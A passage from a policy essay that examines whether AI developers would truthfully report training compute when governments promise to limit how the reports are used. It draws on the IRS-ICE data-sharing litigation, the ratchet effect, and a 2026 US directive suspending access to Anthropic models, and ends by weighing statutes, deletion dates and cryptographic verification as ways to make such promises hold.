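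Letting the authority act on what it rediscovers does not weaken the incentive to report, provided the rediscovery is independent of the report. The committee in Australia relies on this argument, and so does the FAA when it uses its own radar. But officials who have read a report know where to look. If reporting raised the chance of discovery from 30 percent to more than about 35 percent, the small firm would do better to stay silent.

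American criminal law deals with this by putting a heavy burden of proof on the government. Under Kastigar v. United States (1972), prosecutors who have compelled a witness to testify must show that their evidence against that witness came from an entirely independent source. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under this kind of immunity in 1987. Prosecutors had sealed their evidence beforehand and avoided his testimony, but an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

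A rule this strict invites abuse. A developer could fill its report with every damaging fact, then claim that any later case depended on it. The American cyber law limits this by protecting the report and the papers behind it, but not ordinary business records. A compute law could do the same and also require cloud providers to send customer records on a fixed schedule. With monthly records, the authority would learn of the virus run within thirty days of its start. Because the records would arrive whether or not the developer had reported, the authority could easily prove that its evidence didn't depend on the report. The schedule would work only for developers that rent their chips.

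The remaining response is to use reports only for general rules, as the American cyber law allows. Bommasani and colleagues see a similar use for reports of harm from AI systems, which can reveal where existing regulators lack authority. This works well when thousands of companies report, because no single report changes the rules much. With 15 filers, it may be hard to tell a general rule from a refusal. If one company reports a run of 10^27 FLOP and the government then bans runs above 5 × 10^26, the ban is general in form but applies to one company. The small firm would stay silent if it expected its report to add more than €9.5 million to the cost of future rules. A delay could help, for example by exempting any run reported before the government proposed the rule.

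These costs add up, so if a law has several exceptions, their total cost would have to fit within the margin. The government can widen the margin by raising the fine for not reporting. If the fine were €100 million instead of €15 million, the margin would be €35 million, and the small firm would still report even if its chance of refusal were almost 8 percent. A firewall therefore works best alongside a substantial penalty for not reporting.

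Even 8 percent allows a developer little doubt that the government will keep its word. The developer's lawyers would look at whether governments have kept earlier promises of this kind, including those made to taxpayers before the IRS shared data with immigration enforcement in 2025.

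## Whether promises about reported data are kept

A developer must file its report before it knows whether the government will keep its promise about the data. A later government can use the reports for something the earlier one ruled out, as the US Internal Revenue Service did with taxpayer data in 2025. The government can also respect the firewall in every individual case and still use what it has learned to write a stricter rule.

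### Hiding this year to avoid next year's rule

Economists call the second problem the ratchet effect. Soviet planners who saw a factory beat its target tended to raise the target the next year, so a manager with a target of 100 tonnes who could produce 120 had good reason to produce 101. Martin Weitzman analysed this incentive formally in 1980. In 1985 Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole studied a planner who doesn't know a factory's true costs and cannot commit to next year's terms.

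Suppose the small firm from the earlier example faces a mild law this year. A report costs it €2 million in paperwork, and the authority cannot refuse any run. Hiding the run still costs €5 million and carries a 30 percent chance of a €15 million fine. Next year, however, the authority will select every company it knows has trained a model of this size for outside testing, which would cost the firm €40 million.

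| Average cost (€ million) | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Stay silent | 5 + 30% of 15 = 9.5 | 30% of 40 = 12 | 21.5 |

The firm does better to report if it considers only this year, but over two years it does better to hide. It would report if next year's testing cost less than about €10.7 million. It would also report if the authority promised not to use this year's reports to choose companies and the firm thought the chance of a broken promise was below about 27 percent.

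This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An authority will naturally want to use what it learns about the industry, and compute rules do need to change. Erben and colleagues write that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. A promise never to tighten a compute rule would therefore be unwise, and companies would be right to doubt it. A promise to exempt runs already reported is more believable, but it wouldn't help the firm in this example, because the burden falls on the company and not on the reported run.

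Developers can also have an incentive to overstate their compute. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically if the threshold depends on the largest known runs. If duties begin at a tenth of the largest run, a developer that has used 5 × 10^27 FLOP but announces 10^28 raises the threshold from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27. Its largest model is still covered, but any smaller models between those two thresholds are not. A regulator that used the same reports to choose companies for testing and to set the threshold could get figures that were too low from some companies and too high from others.

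### What happened to American tax records

The main recent test of a promise about reported data concerns tax returns. Section 6103 of the American tax code, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, makes returns confidential, with listed exceptions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged undocumented immigrants to file using an ITIN, a taxpayer number it issues to people without a Social Security number. According to Brookings, the IRS said in 2017 that it had no authorisation to share ITIN holders' tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

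In April 2025 the IRS signed an agreement with ICE's parent department. Under it, ICE could submit the names and addresses of people with final deportation orders for the IRS to check against its records, the Latin Times reported. The Economic Policy Institute says the agreement relied on an exception for criminal investigations. Several IRS officials resigned over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

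ICE then asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. By law, an agency making such a request must supply each person's name and address. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for most of the matches, the IRS compared only the name and taxpayer number, and accepted any address entry that contained something like a zip code. A judge later observed that "Don't Care 12345" would have passed this check, according to Thomson Reuters. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee.

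Three lawsuits have challenged the agreement or the way the IRS carried it out.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Federal district court, Washington | The agreement does not break tax law |
| 21 November 2025 | Federal district court, Washington, in a second case | The IRS must stop sharing data except in strict compliance with the statute |
| 5 February 2026 | Federal district court, Massachusetts | ICE and its parent department must not use the data they received |
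| 24 February 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the refusal to block the agreement in the first case |
| 8 September 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the November 2025 order |

A different appeals court heard the government's appeal in the Massachusetts case on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling appears to have been issued since.

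The Washington appeals court's two decisions can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. In the first, the court considered the agreement as written. It thought the statute probably allowed the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a proper request, because the criminal exception protects a taxpayer's address less than the rest of a return. In the second, the court considered what the IRS had done. The IRS had not required ICE to supply real addresses, and it had not limited the data to staff "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case, as the statute requires.

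So the IRS had assured immigrants of more protection than the statute gave them. A developer's lawyers would look for the same weakness in a compute firewall, such as an exception for criminal investigations that lets officials obtain a company's total on request. But the statute's detailed conditions also gave the judges much more to enforce than a general promise of confidentiality would have.

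### Did people stop filing?

Tax preparers have reported losing many clients. María José Solís's firm in Maryland lost more than 550 regular clients in 2026, about 15 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026). The owner of a Virginia firm said she had lost as many as 75 percent, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*. At a Massachusetts nonprofit, immigrant filings fell sharply in 2025, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026).

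These counts come from a few firms whose losses made news, and the agreement was not the only cause. Some of Solís's clients had left the country, voluntarily or by deportation. A new rule requiring at least one parent to have a Social Security number also stopped many families from claiming the child tax credit, which had been a good reason to file. In 2017, when the IRS was still giving its old assurances, preparers in the San Francisco Bay Area reported about 20 percent fewer ITIN filers (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2017). Fear of immigration enforcement can apparently keep people from filing even when the IRS has not shared any data.

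National totals can't establish whether fewer returns with ITINs were filed. The IRS processed about 138 million individual returns in the 2025 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025) and nearly 139 million in 2026, according to *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (Bramwell, 2026). About 3.8 million returns for 2022 included an ITIN. If 15 percent of those disappeared, the national total would fall by only about 0.4 percent, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

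The widely quoted revenue figures are projections. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimated that federal revenue would be about $313 billion lower over 2026 to 2035, with a range from $147 billion to $479 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Could Lose Billions in Revenue* (2025). Fortune reported in April 2025 that the Lab noted considerable uncertainty in the estimate because it depends on how immigrants and their employers behave. The estimate appeared just as the agreement began, so it can't be evidence that the agreement caused anyone to stop filing.

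The court rulings do not seem to have restored confidence quickly. Preparers were still losing clients in spring 2026, months after the first order against the IRS. ICE said it did not use the data to deport people, according to Brookings (2026), but potential filers cannot check this. Tara Watson, a Brookings economist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she expected fewer immigrants to file for many years to come, even under an administration with different policies.

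The IRS may also start asking filers whether they are citizens, nationals or foreigners with permission to work. The question appears in its draft tax form for 2026, according to Mundo Now's *IRS Puts Immigration Status on the Table* (2026). The draft could still change, and the IRS says the answers are for tax compliance. But people deciding whether to file must now consider how a later government could use their answers.

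Some immigrant business owners now file through a limited company, with help from their accountants. They still pay tax, but under a name that reveals less about them. Developers could respond similarly to a broken promise by reporting through a subsidiary or several companies, and the regulator might not notice that its information had become worse.

### A voluntary scheme and a sudden suspension

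Two events in the United States in June 2026 tested how far developers can rely on a limit on government power. Both concerned what models can do, and neither involved a compute report.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The period was reportedly 90 days in a leaked draft, and some companies wanted 14, according to ITPro's *Trump wants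 AI models 90 days before they go public*.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This promise is limited, because one clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and another says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Ten days later, the government used one of those existing powers against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had issued "an export control directive" citing national security authorities, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The directive suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls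 on 30 June, according to an Anthropic post quoted by Willison (2026).

The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so the fullest account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic said the concern was a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued a directive. It isn't clear who told the government about the bypass.

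There is therefore no evidence that Anthropic suffered for something it had volunteered. The order's voluntary framework may not have existed yet, since agencies had until 1 August to design it. The episode supports the more limited conclusion that a promise not to create one kind of restriction does not stop a government from using another. A developer estimating q, the chance that a report leads to a restriction, has to count every power officials could use, including those the reporting law does not mention.

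According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process might also help with compute reporting, because a company can estimate its risk much better if a statute lists the grounds for a refusal and requires officials to give reasons.

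### Ways to make a promise hold

A government can strengthen a promise about reported data by increasing the legal consequences of breaking it, or by keeping less data that anyone could misuse.

| Method | Main weakness | Can a later legislature undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The next president can change it | Yes, and so can the executive alone |
| Statute | Broad exceptions | Yes |
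| Penalties for officials | The government has to enforce them against its own staff | Yes |
| Courts | They usually act after the data has moved | Yes, by changing the law they apply |
| Deletion dates | Data is exposed until the date, and copies may survive | Only for data that still exists |
| Independent holder | The holder may answer to the same government | Yes, if the holder is within its jurisdiction |
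| Verification that gives only a yes or no | Repeated questions can reveal the amount | It can demand full figures, but cannot seize figures the government never had |

Executive policy is the weakest basis for these promises. President Biden's compute reporting order lasted less than fifteen months, and a promise in the same order would have ended with it. The answers to the 2024 survey are better protected because the Defense Production Act, a statute still in force, limits their publication.

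If the promise is written into a statute, a government that wants to break it must either persuade the legislature or find an exception, as the IRS did. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could amend the provision at issue, which could strengthen or weaken the protection. For compute, the drafters could require a separate act of Congress that names the reporting law before reported data is put to any new use. A later Congress could repeal that requirement, but it would have to do so openly.

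Penalties work best against officials who act on their own. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the appeals court warned in September that unlawful "willful disclosure" of tax data carries steep civil and criminal consequences. But an official who follows an agency's legal advice can plausibly deny acting wilfully, and the prosecutors who would bring the case work for the same president. ProPublica's *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout* puts the civil remedy at $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure. If all 47,289 disclosures qualified, the total would be about $47 million. A developer that lost a €500 million model because of one leaked report would get $1,000, unless it could prove its actual damages. A compute statute could instead tie compensation to the loss.

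Courts enforced the tax statute, but ICE had already received the addresses in summer 2025, and the order barring it from using them came the following February. The Massachusetts judge also found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal investigations apart from civil enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The Washington order requires the IRS to give the court advance notice of new disclosures, under seal if necessary, and a similar rule could be useful for compute. If a compute law required 30 days' notice to the company or a judge, the company could challenge a disclosure before it happened.

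Deletion dates reduce the number of future governments that could break the promise. If there is a 10 percent chance in any year that the government misuses the reports, the chance over ten years is about 65 percent. If the authority deletes each report after two years, the chance is 19 percent. The small firm in the ratchet example, which needed the chance of misuse to be below about 27 percent, would accept deletion after two years but not after five. The regulator would lose the record it needs to see how a developer's compute has grown, although it could keep industry totals when enough companies filed to hide each one's figures. Deletion does not protect the developer if another agency keeps a copy, so the same date would have to apply to anyone who received the data.

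Whoever holds the data has to be independent of the people most likely to want it. The IRS was already separate from ICE, but both belonged to the executive branch, and the exchange went ahead even though some IRS officials resigned over it. A body that answered to the legislature or a court would be harder to pressure. Cloud providers could perhaps help, since Erben and colleagues think they could verify compute use without seeing proprietary information. A domestic legislature could still order any of these holders to hand over the data. A foreign or international holder would be harder to compel, but many governments would refuse to let one hold sensitive information about their leading companies.

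Verification could also be designed to reveal only whether a run crossed the threshold. In one version, the developer's chips would keep a sealed log of their work. The developer would then produce a cryptographic proof that the logged total was below 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator could check the proof without seeing the log. This depends on chips that record their work securely, and that technology is not ready. This approach also protects companies below the threshold much better than companies above it, because a company whose run has crossed the threshold has to reveal the fact that triggers the duties.

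A regulator could use seven yes-or-no questions, each at a well-chosen threshold, to estimate the compute used in any run between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to within about 4 percent. The law would have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often the regulator could add new ones. Otherwise the regulator would gradually collect the compute figures that the system was designed to leave out.

A promise about reported data also can't protect a developer from a later law that demands the developer's own records. European law already requires providers to document their training compute, so a provider would still have the figure after a regulator deleted the report.
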